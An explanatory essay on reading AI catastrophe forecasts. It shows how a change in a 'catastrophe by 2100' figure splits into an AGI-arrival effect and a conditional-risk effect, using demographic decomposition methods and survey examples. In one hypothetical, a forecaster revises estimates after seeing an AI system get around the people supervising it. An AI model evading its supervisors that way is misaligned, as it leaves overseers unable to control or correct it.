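# Mistaking shifts in fixed-horizon AI risk estimates for changes in conditional risk

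## What does a "catastrophe by 2100" figure measure?

Researchers, forecasting panels and surveys often express the danger from artificial intelligence as a single probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe before some date, usually 2100. "Catastrophe" mostly means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Most people who give such a figure are worried about AI much more advanced than what exists at the time. The figure therefore combines two judgments, one about whether that AI will exist before the date and one about how likely it would be to cause a catastrophe if it did.

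Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives before 2100, and a 10% chance that it ends in catastrophe if it does arrive. The forecaster's by-2100 figure is then 5%. After a few years of fast progress, the forecaster raises the first estimate to 80% but has learned nothing that would change the second, so the by-2100 figure rises to 8%. The forecaster now thinks advanced AI is more likely to arrive this century, but no more likely to end in catastrophe if it does. A reader who sees only the rise from 5% to 8% will probably conclude, wrongly, that the forecaster thinks AI has become more than 50% more dangerous.

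### Two factors and a missing term

Some vocabulary makes the mistake easier to see. A *fixed-horizon figure* is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens before a stated calendar date, the horizon. *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) means AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work. A person's *timelines* are their probabilities for when AGI will arrive, and the *arrival probability* is the chance that it arrives before the horizon. *Conditional risk* is the probability of catastrophe before the horizon, given that AGI arrives before it. Then, roughly:

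fixed-horizon figure = arrival probability × conditional risk

The identity also works backwards, giving the conditional risk that a fixed-horizon estimate implies. In a report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability of the relevant kind of advanced AI by 2070 at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives a conditional risk of just under 8%. He had therefore implied that if he saw machines able to outdo humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure of avoiding doom. In a 2023 essay he wrote that he expected to be much more scared than that, and that the 5% had been too low.

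The same essay has an example, which Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, of a figure that rises while conditional risk stays the same. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles down the river. If there is none, a sign one mile down will tell you so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You pass the one-mile mark and see no sign. Your chance of dying is now 10%, although the chance that a waterfall would be big enough to kill you hasn't changed. You could have predicted, with 80% confidence, that your estimate would go up. Carlsmith applies this to people who think that AGI by 2070 is more likely than not and that the risk from it is small. They should expect to get more worried as AGI looks more certain, and less worried later if it proves not to be dangerous. The example assumes that you learn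 nothing about the waterfall's size on the way. If evidence about how dangerous AGI is comes in early, conditional risk will change too.

The product leaves out harm from AI that falls short of AGI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all that covers people using powerful AI to design biological weapons or launch cyberattacks as well as systems that slip out of human control, and the first of these may not need AGI at all. The full identity has a second term:

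fixed-horizon figure = arrival probability × conditional risk + (1 − arrival probability) × risk without AGI

Carlsmith works through a sum of this form for a hypothetical future model. He supposes an 80% chance that it is "scary smart", with a 50% chance of doom if it is and 10% if it isn't. The total is 42%, with 40 points from the first term and two from the second. In the opening example, including a 1% risk if AGI doesn't arrive would make the figure rise from 5.5% to 8.2%. This is a slightly smaller rise than before, because the probability that shifts to "AGI arrives" already carried a 1% risk. The product alone is probably good enough for most published figures. It would be a poor guide for someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic in the next fifteen years, since most of that person's figure comes from the second term and earlier AGI would barely change it.

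How the total splits into arrival probability and conditional risk also depends on what counts as AGI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Another group estimated when machines could take over every occupation, a similar-sounding milestone, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this gap among the limitations of expert surveys. The probability of arrival by 2100 is therefore above one half on the first wording and below it on the second. If a by-2100 catastrophe figure were simply arrival probability multiplied by conditional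 risk, a figure of 5% would imply a conditional risk under 10% on the first wording and over 10% on the second. An arrival probability from one survey can't safely be combined with a catastrophe figure from another unless both use the same definition of AGI.

Conditional risk is an average over the possible arrival dates of AGI. The *date-specific risk* is the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives in a particular year or period, and the *date mix* is how the arrival probability is spread over the years before the horizon. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 12% if AGI arrives before 2050 and 8% if it arrives between 2050 and 2100. If the two periods are equally likely, conditional risk is 10%. If the probability shifts so that the earlier period has three quarters of it, conditional risk rises to 11%, even though neither date-specific risk has changed.

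When a fixed-horizon figure changes, the *arrival effect* is the part due to a changed arrival probability, and the *risk effect* is the part due to a changed conditional risk. Separating them properly takes a little more arithmetic, but a quick check is to compare the new figure with the *arrival ceiling*, which is the old figure divided by the old arrival probability. Earlier arrival alone cannot raise the figure above this ceiling, which is 10% in the opening example.

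### Four questions that all get called P(doom)

Outside formal surveys, people mostly talk about *P(doom)*, a person's probability of AI catastrophe, often given without a time horizon or definition. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with no date on any of them. In the 2024 post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King wanted people to drop the term, partly because it can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5–10 years, within 80–200 years, shortly after AGI or shortly after superintelligence. King adds in a footnote that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means "ever".

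Some people attach a calendar date to their estimate, which gives a fixed-horizon figure. The model in *AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* puts catastrophe from misaligned AGI at 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100, so extending the horizon by thirty years nearly quadruples the estimate. The date is also easy to overlook. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate for this century to address how likely artificial superintelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe, and calls the number reasonable if superintelligence has a high probability of arriving this century. If that probability were only 50%, Ord's 10% would imply a conditional risk of about 20%.

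Others count years from the day of speaking, which gives a *rolling-horizon figure*. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He called the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. A rolling window moves forward with the date of the estimate. Someone certain that AGI will come in 2040, with a 10% chance of catastrophe soon afterwards, should therefore answer roughly zero for "the next ten years" in 2026 and 10% in 2031, without having changed their mind.

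In a conditional question, respondents assume that AGI arrives. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked about the two factors separately in a 2023 essay contest. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for the probability of AGI by 2043 and for the probability of existential catastrophe through loss of control, conditional on AGI by 2070. Grace and colleagues told researchers to assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100% among its possible long-run effects. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Neither conditional question sets a deadline for the catastrophe, so the answers are close but not identical to conditional risk as defined above.

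The last version has no time limit. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of their respondents how likely it is that further progress in AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, and got a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026) used the same wording to ask 241 language models, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports their median answer. The models were probably repeating published polls, as Kauk says, so their answers aren't much evidence about the risk. Kauk also mentions that estimates from subject experts and *superforecasters*, people selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments, differ by roughly a factor of ten.

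Suppose the forecaster from the opening example changes only their timelines, raising the chance of AGI within 30 years from 20% to 50% and the chance of AGI by 2100 from 50% to 80%. In this example, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, and any catastrophe follows soon after it.

| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100? | 5% | 8% |
| Catastrophe within the next 30 years? | 2% | 5% |
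| Catastrophe, given that AGI arrives? | 10% | 10% |
| Catastrophe at any time? | 10% | 10% |

The news changes the answers to the two questions with a deadline but not the other two, with two exceptions. The conditional answer will change if the forecaster thinks AGI is more dangerous in some decades than in others. The answer with no time limit will change if the news also affects how likely the forecaster thinks AGI is ever to arrive. A skeptic who goes from "probably never" to "probably by 2060" has to raise that answer, even if their conditional risk stays the same.

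This assumes that people answer the question as worded, which they may not. Grace and colleagues gave another 655 respondents the no-limit question with "within the next 100 years" added. The median was again 5%, and the mean was 14.4%, against 16.2% without the limit. The answers varied so widely that this 1.8-point gap is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within a century, or many of them may have paid little attention to the time limit. We can't tell which from the survey.

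Two figures may also refer to different events. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that P(doom) could mean AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by a takeover, or something else. Someone who counts any loss of human control will give a higher number than someone who counts only extinction, even if they agree about timelines and how dangerous AGI is.

### Why it matters which factor moved

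In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder that has since closed, published estimates of AGI timing and risk and offered $500,000 for any analysis that persuaded it to change one of them by enough. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%. It put the chance of extinction or a drastically curtailed future through loss of control at 15%, conditional on AGI by 2070. The upper thresholds for the prize were 45% for the first estimate and 35% for the second.

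If the 15% also applies to AGI that arrives by 2043, the fund's initial estimate of the chance that AGI arrives by then and eventually ends in catastrophe is 3%. An essay that won the arrival prize would have raised this to 6.75%, and one that won the risk prize would have raised it to 7%. Someone who saw only the combined figure could hardly tell which estimate had changed, but the fund would need to respond differently in each case. If AGI is expected sooner, the fund has fewer years to work on the same problem, so it should favor work that produces results soon and speed up the rest. If the conditional risk is higher, the fund has as many years as before, but the safety work it was counting on when it settled on 15% now looks much less adequate, and doing the same work faster wouldn't fix that.

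Conditional risk depends partly on when AGI arrives, because it already includes the preparation that people expect. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that Ord's 10% allows for the serious effort he thinks humanity will make, and that the risk without any such effort would probably be far higher. Someone who keeps conditional risk at 10% while expecting AGI sooner is therefore assuming that the preparation will still be ready in time. Anyone who doubts this has reason to raise conditional risk as well, but that reason comes from a judgment about preparation rather than from the by-2100 figure.

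Readers may also make the opposite error and mistake later arrival for greater safety. If the forecaster's probability of AGI arriving by 2100 falls from 80% to 50%, the by-2100 catastrophe figure drops from 8% to 5%, but conditional risk is still 10%. If AGI instead arrives after 2100 and is just as dangerous then, the three percentage points of risk have only moved past the cutoff. Similarly, postponing an operation until next January eliminates a patient's chance of dying in surgery this year without making the operation safer.

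Later arrival can still be good news if there is a reason to think the extra time helps. *My AI Vibes are Shifting* lists receding AGI timelines under "less risk" because a slower path raises the chance of a substantial period for regulation while AI grows. That is a claim about conditional risk, and it may well be right, but it depends on what regulators would do with the time. If they did nothing with an extra decade, conditional risk would stay at 10% and only the by-2100 figure would fall.

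## How can a change be divided between arrival and conditional risk?

When only one of the two factors changes, it accounts for the whole change in a fixed-horizon figure, but often both change. Suppose that over a few years a forecaster raises the chance that AGI arrives by 2100 from 60% to 90%, and conditional risk from 10% to 12%. The by-2100 figure rises from 6% to 10.8%, an increase of 4.8 percentage points. Both revisions contributed, so we need a rule for dividing the 4.8 points between them before we can say how much of the increase reflects a belief that AGI is more dangerous.

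### The midpoint division

The usual rule multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's old and new values:

change in figure = (change in arrival × average conditional risk) + (change in conditional risk × average arrival)

The first product is the arrival effect and the second is the risk effect. In the example, arrival rose by 30 points while conditional risk averaged 11%, so the arrival effect is 0.30 × 0.11, or 3.3 points. Conditional risk rose by 2 points while arrival averaged 75%, so the risk effect is 0.02 × 0.75, or 1.5 points. The two effects add up to the full change of 4.8 points.

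The two parts always add up to the change in the figure. If the arrival probability goes from *a* to *A* and the conditional risk from *r* to *R*, twice the right-hand side of the formula is (*A* − *a*)(*r* + *R*) + (*R* − *r*)(*a* + *A*). When this is multiplied out, the mixed terms *Ar* and *aR* cancel, leaving 2*AR* − 2*ar*, which is twice the change in the figure.

The by-2100 figure can be drawn as the area of a rectangle whose width is the arrival probability and whose height is the conditional risk. The rectangle grows from 60% wide and 10% high to 90% wide and 12% high. The added area consists of a strip down the side worth 3.0 points (30% × 10%), a strip along the top worth 1.2 points (60% × 2%), and a corner worth 0.6 points (30% × 2%). The side strip comes from the change in arrival and the top strip from the change in risk. The corner exists only because both factors changed,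 and the midpoint division gives half of it to each.

If a forecaster also puts some probability on catastrophe without AGI, the arrival effect becomes the change in the probability of arrival times the average difference between conditional risk and the risk without AGI. If the risk without AGI stays at 1%, the arrival effect in the example falls from 3.3 to 3.0 points and the risk effect is still 1.5. If the risk without AGI changes, there is a third effect, equal to that change times the average probability that AGI doesn't arrive.

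### Changing one factor at a time

Changing the factors one at a time gives a split that depends on the order, because whichever factor changes second gets the whole corner of the rectangle. Raising arrival to 90% first, with conditional risk still at 10%, takes the figure from 6% to 9%, so arrival gets 3.0 points. Raising conditional risk to 12% then takes the figure to 10.8%, so risk gets 1.8 points. If conditional risk rises first, the figure goes from 6% to 7.2%, so risk gets 1.2 points and arrival gets the other 3.6.

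In this example the order makes little difference, but with larger changes it can reverse which factor appears to contribute more. Suppose arrival goes from 20% to 80% and conditional risk from 10% to 30%, so that the fixed-horizon estimate goes from 2% to 24%. If a writer changes arrival first, arrival accounts for 6 of the 22 points and conditional risk for 16. If the writer changes conditional risk first, arrival accounts for 18 points and conditional risk for 4. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. The midpoint division gives 12 points to arrival and 10 to conditional risk.

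Averaging the two orders gives the midpoint answer. In the original example, arrival gets 3.0 points in one order and 3.6 in the other, for an average of 3.3. Risk gets 1.8 and 1.2, for an average of 1.5. This is a simple case of the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among a group of players. Each player gets the average of what they add over all the orders in which the players could join the group. In *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (2013), the economist Anthony Shorrocks used the Shapley value to build a general method for dividing measures such as inequality among contributing factors, treating each factor as a player.

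*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties of this method. The contributions add up to the total, don't depend on the order of the factors, and are linear in the outcome, so doubling the outcome doubles each of them. A factor that never affects the outcome gets a contribution of zero. Only this method has all four properties. In one of the paper's worked examples, the outcome includes a product of two inputs, and each input gets half of that term, just as each factor gets half of the corner here.

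These are reasonable properties to want in an accounting method, but they don't show that the midpoint split reflects what the forecaster was thinking. When the corner is large, it's worth giving the range as well, as in "arrival accounts for 12 of the 22 points, or between 6 and 18 depending on the order". Giving only the 12 would overstate how certain the split is.

Ratios avoid the problem because the order of the changes doesn't matter. In the original example, arrival grew by a factor of 1.5 and conditional risk by a factor of 1.2, so the figure grew by a factor of 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. These ratios are enough to show which of the two changed more in proportion. The midpoint division gives an answer in percentage points, which is how most reports describe these changes.

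### Where the method comes from

Demographers faced this problem long before AI forecasters did. A town with many old residents will have a high death rate even if people of each age are as healthy there as anywhere else. To compare it with a younger town, you have to separate the effect of the age mix from that of the death rates at each age. Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for doing this in "Components of a Difference between Two Rates" (1955). Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, reproduce her formula, which weights the difference in composition by the average of the two groups' rates, and the difference in rates by the average of their compositions. The idea was already in use in the 1940s, according to Wu and Kaplan, who cite a footnote of Kitagawa's.

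Prithwis Das Gupta's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, extended the method to any number of factors. One of its examples has the same structure as a catastrophe figure. In 1980 data, average earnings were $13,704 for white men in the United States and $7,847 for Black men, counting men who earned nothing. Each average is the proportion of men who earned anything multiplied by the average among those who did. The proportion who earned corresponds to the arrival probability, and the average among earners to conditional risk. Under the midpoint division, about $4,370 of the $5,857 gap comes from differences in what earners made and about $1,487 from differences in the proportion who earned.

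Another of Das Gupta's examples shows that using the old values as weights for both factors can give parts that don't add up to the total change. The US birth rate fell from 19.435 per 1,000 people in 1940 to 15.899 in 1988, a drop of 3.536. With 1940 weights, lower birth rates within each age and sex group account for 2.940 of the drop and the changed age and sex structure for 0.620, which add up to 3.560. The midpoint division gives 2.928 and 0.608, which add up to exactly 3.536. In the AI example, using the old values for both weights would give 3.0 points to arrival and 1.2 to risk, and leave 0.6 unexplained. Kitagawa also offered a version that reports this remainder separately, as an interaction between the two factors. That is honest, but a reader who wants to know how much of a rise came from earlier arrival still has to decide how to treat the remainder.

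Economists have a closely related tool, the *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, named after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published a paper on it in 1973 without knowing of Kitagawa's work. They compared the average wages of two groups by fitting a regression to each, then divided the gap into a part due to differences in the workers' characteristics, such as schooling, and a part due to differences in how much pay went with each characteristic. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case. The two methods give identical answers when the outcome is yes-or-no, the characteristics are categories, the regression is linear and fitted by least squares, and both use the same weights. Kitagawa's method has the advantage of needing only the rates for each group, not the individual records behind them. It can also handle risk that varies with the arrival date if arrival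 periods replace age groups.

### What the two effects do and don't mean

The arrival and risk effects can have opposite signs. If arrival goes from 60% to 90% while conditional risk falls from 10% to 8%, the headline estimate rises from 6% to 7.2%. The arrival effect is +2.7 points and the risk effect is −1.5. Someone who saw only the headline estimate might report that the forecaster had become a little more worried about how AGI would turn out, when the forecaster had become less worried. If conditional risk fell to 6.7% instead, the headline estimate would stay at about 6% despite both changes.

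When the two parts have opposite signs, it's better to report them in percentage points, because shares of the total change stop making sense. Arrival would account for 225% of the rise from 6% to 7.2%, and conditional risk for −125%. Das Gupta expresses the two parts of the earnings gap as shares of the total only after noting that both are positive.

Das Gupta warns that the effects need not be causes, and that some hidden force may lie behind several of them. Kitagawa had made a similar point about populations, writing that "changes in rates and composition are seldom independent". The same is probably true of AI forecasts. A forecaster who sees an AI system complete a month of research unaided, and also sees it get around the people supervising it, may revise both estimates because of that one event. The division into 3.3 and 1.5 points would still be correct, but it would be wrong to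 say that two separate developments had changed the forecaster's mind. The risk effect also needn't reflect new evidence about danger, since it includes any shift of probability toward arrival dates the forecaster already thought were worse.

### When forecasters publish only the headline figure

Dividing a change this way requires both factors at both dates, but many forecasters publish only the by-2100 figure, which isn't enough to determine either factor. Suppose the forecaster who began at 6%, with arrival at 60% and conditional risk at 10%, later gives 9% and no further details. At least three different changes could produce that figure. Arrival could have risen to 90% with conditional risk still at 10%, or stayed at 60% while conditional risk rose to 15%. The forecaster could also have pushed timelines back, lowering arrival to 50%, and raised conditional risk to 18%.

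The arrival ceiling can sometimes settle the matter anyway. An arrival probability can't go above 100%, and if AGI were certain to arrive by 2100, the by-2100 figure would simply equal conditional risk. So the ceiling, the old figure divided by the old arrival probability, is just the old conditional risk. In the main example the ceiling is 10% and the new figure is 10.8%, so conditional risk must have gone up. We can even say by how much at the least. Conditional risk is never below the fixed-horizon figure, so it must now be 10.8% or more. (It is in fact 12%.)

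How strict this test is depends entirely on the old arrival probability.

| Old arrival probability | Most that earlier arrival alone can multiply the figure by |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.00 |
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 65% | 1.54 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 95% | 1.05 |

If someone was already 95% sure of AGI by 2100, almost any noticeable rise in their risk estimate means their conditional risk has gone up. If they gave AGI a 20% chance, their estimate could rise fivefold with no change in conditional risk. At 65%, the arrival probability Carlsmith used for 2070, a 5% estimate could rise to at most 7.7% without such a change.

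A reader who doesn't know the old arrival probability can divide the old risk figure by the new one to find the highest arrival probability at which earlier arrival could explain the whole rise. If a forecaster's figure goes from 5% to 8%, the result is 62.5%, so earlier arrival can explain the whole rise only if the forecaster used to put the chance of arrival at 62.5% or less. Anything the forecaster has said about timelines may be enough to judge whether that is plausible.

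The test works in one direction only. If a figure stays under the ceiling, the change could have come from arrival, conditional risk or both. A falling figure has no equivalent floor, because later arrival alone can reduce it to zero.

Rounding weakens the test further. With an old arrival probability of 65%, an estimate of 5% has a ceiling of 7.7%, so a rise to 8% would exceed it. But if the 5% was rounded from 5.4%, the ceiling was 8.3%, and a higher arrival probability alone could explain the rise. People who think in round numbers may mean anything from 3% to 7% when they say 5%, so a new estimate only slightly over the ceiling is weak evidence that conditional risk rose.

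The ceiling also leaves out catastrophe without AGI, but the effect is small. If the main example included a 1% risk without AGI, the old figure would be 6.4% and the ceiling 10.7%. The true limit would still be 10%, since that would be the figure if AGI were certain. A rise above 10.7% would therefore still rule out arrival as the only cause, but it could reflect greater fear of either AGI or something else, such as an engineered pandemic. The ceiling also assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives.

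A range for the arrival probability may not show whether conditional risk rose or fell. If interviews suggest that the forecaster whose figure went from 6% to 9% now has an arrival probability between 80% and 95%, the new conditional risk is between 9.5% and 11.3%. Earlier arrival accounts for at least 2.1 of the 3 points, so it is the main cause, but conditional risk may have risen or fallen slightly from 10%.

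### Medians don't multiply

Surveys and forecasting panels often publish an arrival probability and a risk estimate as well as a combined figure, but each number is usually a median, and the formula doesn't hold for medians. The example below shows a panel of three people who never change their estimates of conditional risk.

| | Conditional risk | Arrival, first round | Figure, first round | Arrival, second round | Figure, second round |
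|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Carla | 40% | 20% | 8% | 60% | 24% |
| Median | 10% | 50% | 5% | 60% | 5% |

In the first round, the median arrival probability times the median risk is 5%, which matches the median figure. Then Carla comes to expect AGI sooner, and in the second round the medians multiply to 6% while the median figure stays at 5%. If an analyst divides that 5% by the median arrival probability, the result is a conditional risk of 8.3%, down from 10%. Putting these numbers into the midpoint formula gives an arrival effect of +0.9 points and a risk effect of −0.9. The analyst would report that the panel had grown more optimistic about AGI, even though none of its members had.

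Real gaps can be much bigger. Carlsmith's report breaks the risk into six steps, and in 2023 a group of superforecasters gave a probability for each one. Their medians for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, while their median for the overall risk was 1%. Some of that fivefold difference may be due to individuals whose six answers didn't multiply to their own overall estimate, but anyone who inferred the group's overall view from the six medians alone would have put it far too low.

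Multiplying the panel's average arrival probability by its average conditional risk doesn't give its average fixed-horizon risk either. In the first round, the two averages are 53% and 17%, which multiply to 9.2%, but the average fixed-horizon risk is only 4.9%. The product is too high because the members who are most confident that AGI will arrive give the lowest conditional risks.

The solution is to apply the midpoint division to each person and then average the results. Carla's figure rose by 16 points, all of it an arrival effect, and the others' figures didn't change. The panel's mean therefore rose by 5.3 points, all of which is correctly counted as an arrival effect. This works because the change in a mean equals the mean of the individual changes, which isn't generally true of medians. But a mean can depend heavily on one person, as this one does on Carla, so it helps to report how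 many members changed their answers and in which direction.

### Changes in membership and method

Individual answers are also the best protection against being misled by changes in a panel's membership. Suppose that after the first round Ana leaves and Dev joins, with arrival at 90% and conditional risk at 10%, and that Ben and Carla don't change their answers. The median headline figure rises from 5% to 8%. The median arrival probability is still 50% and the median conditional risk is still 10%, so the published medians for the two factors don't explain the rise.

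Engelberg, Manski and Williams, in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, documented the problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economic predictions from a changing panel. They recommend studying individual forecasters' predictions over time. They warn against the traditional practice of reading trends from the aggregate unless the analyst knows why people join and leave, because it mixes up changes in people's expectations with changes in who is answering. Tracking individuals measures changes of mind, though those who stay may not be typical of those who leave. An anonymous survey that draws a new sample each time can't track individuals, so an analyst can only check whether the two samples are alike in field, seniority and whatever else might affect the answers.

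How a survey asks for probabilities can matter even more than whom it asks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a long tournament on threats to humanity, also asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up that gave examples of low probabilities and asked for odds, the median was about 1 in 15 million. No plausible change in timelines or danger could move a figure that far. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That seems reasonable, but it is an opinion that the employee offered without testing those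 groups.

Keeping the wording fixed is the obvious precaution. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys of AI researchers, which include the survey by Grace and colleagues, gives this as the reason for asking almost exactly the same questions every time. Earlier rounds had shown that answers depend on framing, so the group also kept all of its alternative framings. Fixed wording can't make the level of an answer trustworthy, but it can make the change between surveys more trustworthy. If the phrasing adds two percentage points to everyone's answer in both years, the difference between the years is still correct. If it doubles everyone's answer, the difference will be twice what it should be, but the ratio will still be correct. The precaution fails if people come to understand the same words differently. Researchers may well understand "human-level machine intelligence" differently after several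 years of using capable chatbots.

The method also includes how answers are aggregated. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean answer on extinction or permanent disempowerment was more than three times the median. A journalist who compared one year's median with a later year's mean could therefore report that the estimated risk had tripled, even if no respondent had changed their answer.

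A changed method is therefore a third possible source of movement, alongside arrival and risk:

change in figure = method effect + arrival effect + risk effect

Suppose that the forecaster who went from 6% to 10.8% had been counting only human extinction, and now also counts permanent loss of human control. The new published figure is 13%, a rise of 7 points. Under the old definition, the forecaster would say 10.8% today, so the change of definition (the method effect) accounts for 2.2 points. The other 4.8 points divide as before, into 3.3 for arrival and 1.5 for conditional risk. The order matters here too, because the broader definition might have added a different amount to the old 6%. If both amounts are known, averaging them treats the method like any other factor.

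Survey organizers can measure the effect of new wording by giving the old wording to a random half of respondents and the new wording to the rest. If only the aggregation has changed, anyone with the original answers can recalculate the old figure using the new method. But if the organizers changed the question and nobody answered the old version again, nobody can recover the effect of the new question from the published numbers, and any division of the change in the estimate between arrival and conditional risk will count that effect as one or the other.

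## Why do figures for near dates move more than figures for 2100?

How much a change in timelines moves a fixed-horizon figure depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose a forecaster puts conditional risk at 10% for any horizon, and a run of impressive AI results raises their probability of AGI by 2030 from 10% to 50% and by 2100 from 90% to 98%. Their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 rises from 1% to 5%, while their estimate for 2100 rises from 9% to 9.8%. A newspaper could accurately report that the forecaster's estimate had quintupled or that it had hardly changed, depending on which date it used.

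Earlier arrival raises a fixed-horizon figure only by moving probability from after the horizon to before it. Before the news, the forecaster put 10% on AGI by 2030, 80% on the rest of the century and 10% on later or never. Afterwards the split is 50%, 48% and 2%. All 40 points that moved to before 2030 are new to the by-2030 figure, but only 8 are new to the by-2100 figure, which already included the other 32. Under the arrival ceiling, earlier arrival alone could have multiplied the by-2030 figure by at most ten and the by-2100 figure by at most 1.11.

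A person's one-year or five-year figure may therefore mainly reflect their timelines, even when their by-2100 figure depends almost entirely on conditional risk. Which dates count as near varies from person to person, though. The AI researchers whose combined forecast for automating every occupation reached 50% only in 2116 could have raised a by-2100 figure considerably just by shortening their timelines.

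### The lag between arrival and catastrophe

A catastrophe may also come some time after the AI that causes it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) separates several things that people mean by "timelines": the time until an AI has some capability, until human decisions no longer matter, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. If these are years apart, a catastrophe caused by AGI that arrives just before the horizon would come too late to be counted.

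Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, exactly two years after it arrives. The by-2030 figure is then 10% of the chance of AGI by 2028, so if that chance goes from 10% to 30%, the figure rises from 1% to 3%. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 also goes from 40% to 50%. Conditional risk, which counts only catastrophes before the horizon, then rises from 2.5% (1% ÷ 40%) to 6% (3% ÷ 50%). The midpoint division attributes 0.4 points of the figure's 2-point rise to arrival and 1.6 to conditional risk, and the new figure is above the arrival ceiling of 2.5%. But the forecaster doesn't think AGI has become more dangerous, only that it is more likely to arrive early enough to cause a catastrophe before 2030.

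We can correct for this by moving the arrival cutoff back by the length of the lag. If we use the chance of AGI by 2028, the full 2 points are an arrival effect. This requires a rough estimate of the lag, which few forecasters give. The correction hardly matters for 2100, because someone who expects AGI this century will usually give nearly the same chance of it arriving by 2098 as by 2100.

### Drift as time passes

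A fixed-horizon figure also changes when there is no news, because the time left before the horizon gets shorter. Suppose AGI arrives at a constant rate of 3% a year, so that the chance it arrives within *n* years is 1 − e^(−0.03*n*), and suppose conditional risk is 10% with no lag. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2036 and the forecaster still believes in the same rate, the estimates change as follows.

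| Horizon | Arrival, seen from 2026 | Arrival, seen from 2036 | Catastrophe figure, 2026 | Catastrophe figure, 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 34% | 11% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| By 2100 | 89% | 85% | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| Within 30 years | 59% | 59% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The by-2040 figure falls by two thirds over ten years, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything. The by-2100 figure falls by less than half a percentage point, and the rolling 30-year figure stays the same.

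So a figure for a near date can stay the same even when the forecaster's beliefs have changed a lot. If the forecaster still said 3.4% for 2040 when asked in 2036, they would have had to raise the arrival rate from 3% to about 10.5% a year, or conditional risk from 10% to about 30%. Even a lower figure can reflect an upward revision. If the forecaster said 2% in 2036, that would be 1.4 points lower than in 2026, but 0.9 points higher than the 1.1% their old beliefs would imply by then. Before dividing a change between arrival and risk, it is best to work out what the old beliefs would imply today, given that AGI hasn't arrived, and divide only the difference between that and the new figure.

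The constant rate is a simplification. If someone expects the rate to climb over the next decade, their rolling figure will rise each year. Someone who takes each year without AGI as evidence that it is hard to build will lower the rate, and both kinds of figure will fall faster than in the table.

### The timeline updates of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its timelines repeatedly in 2026. In January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had lengthened his timelines. He soon shortened them again. One milestone the group forecasts is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone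 moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because the length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had expected.

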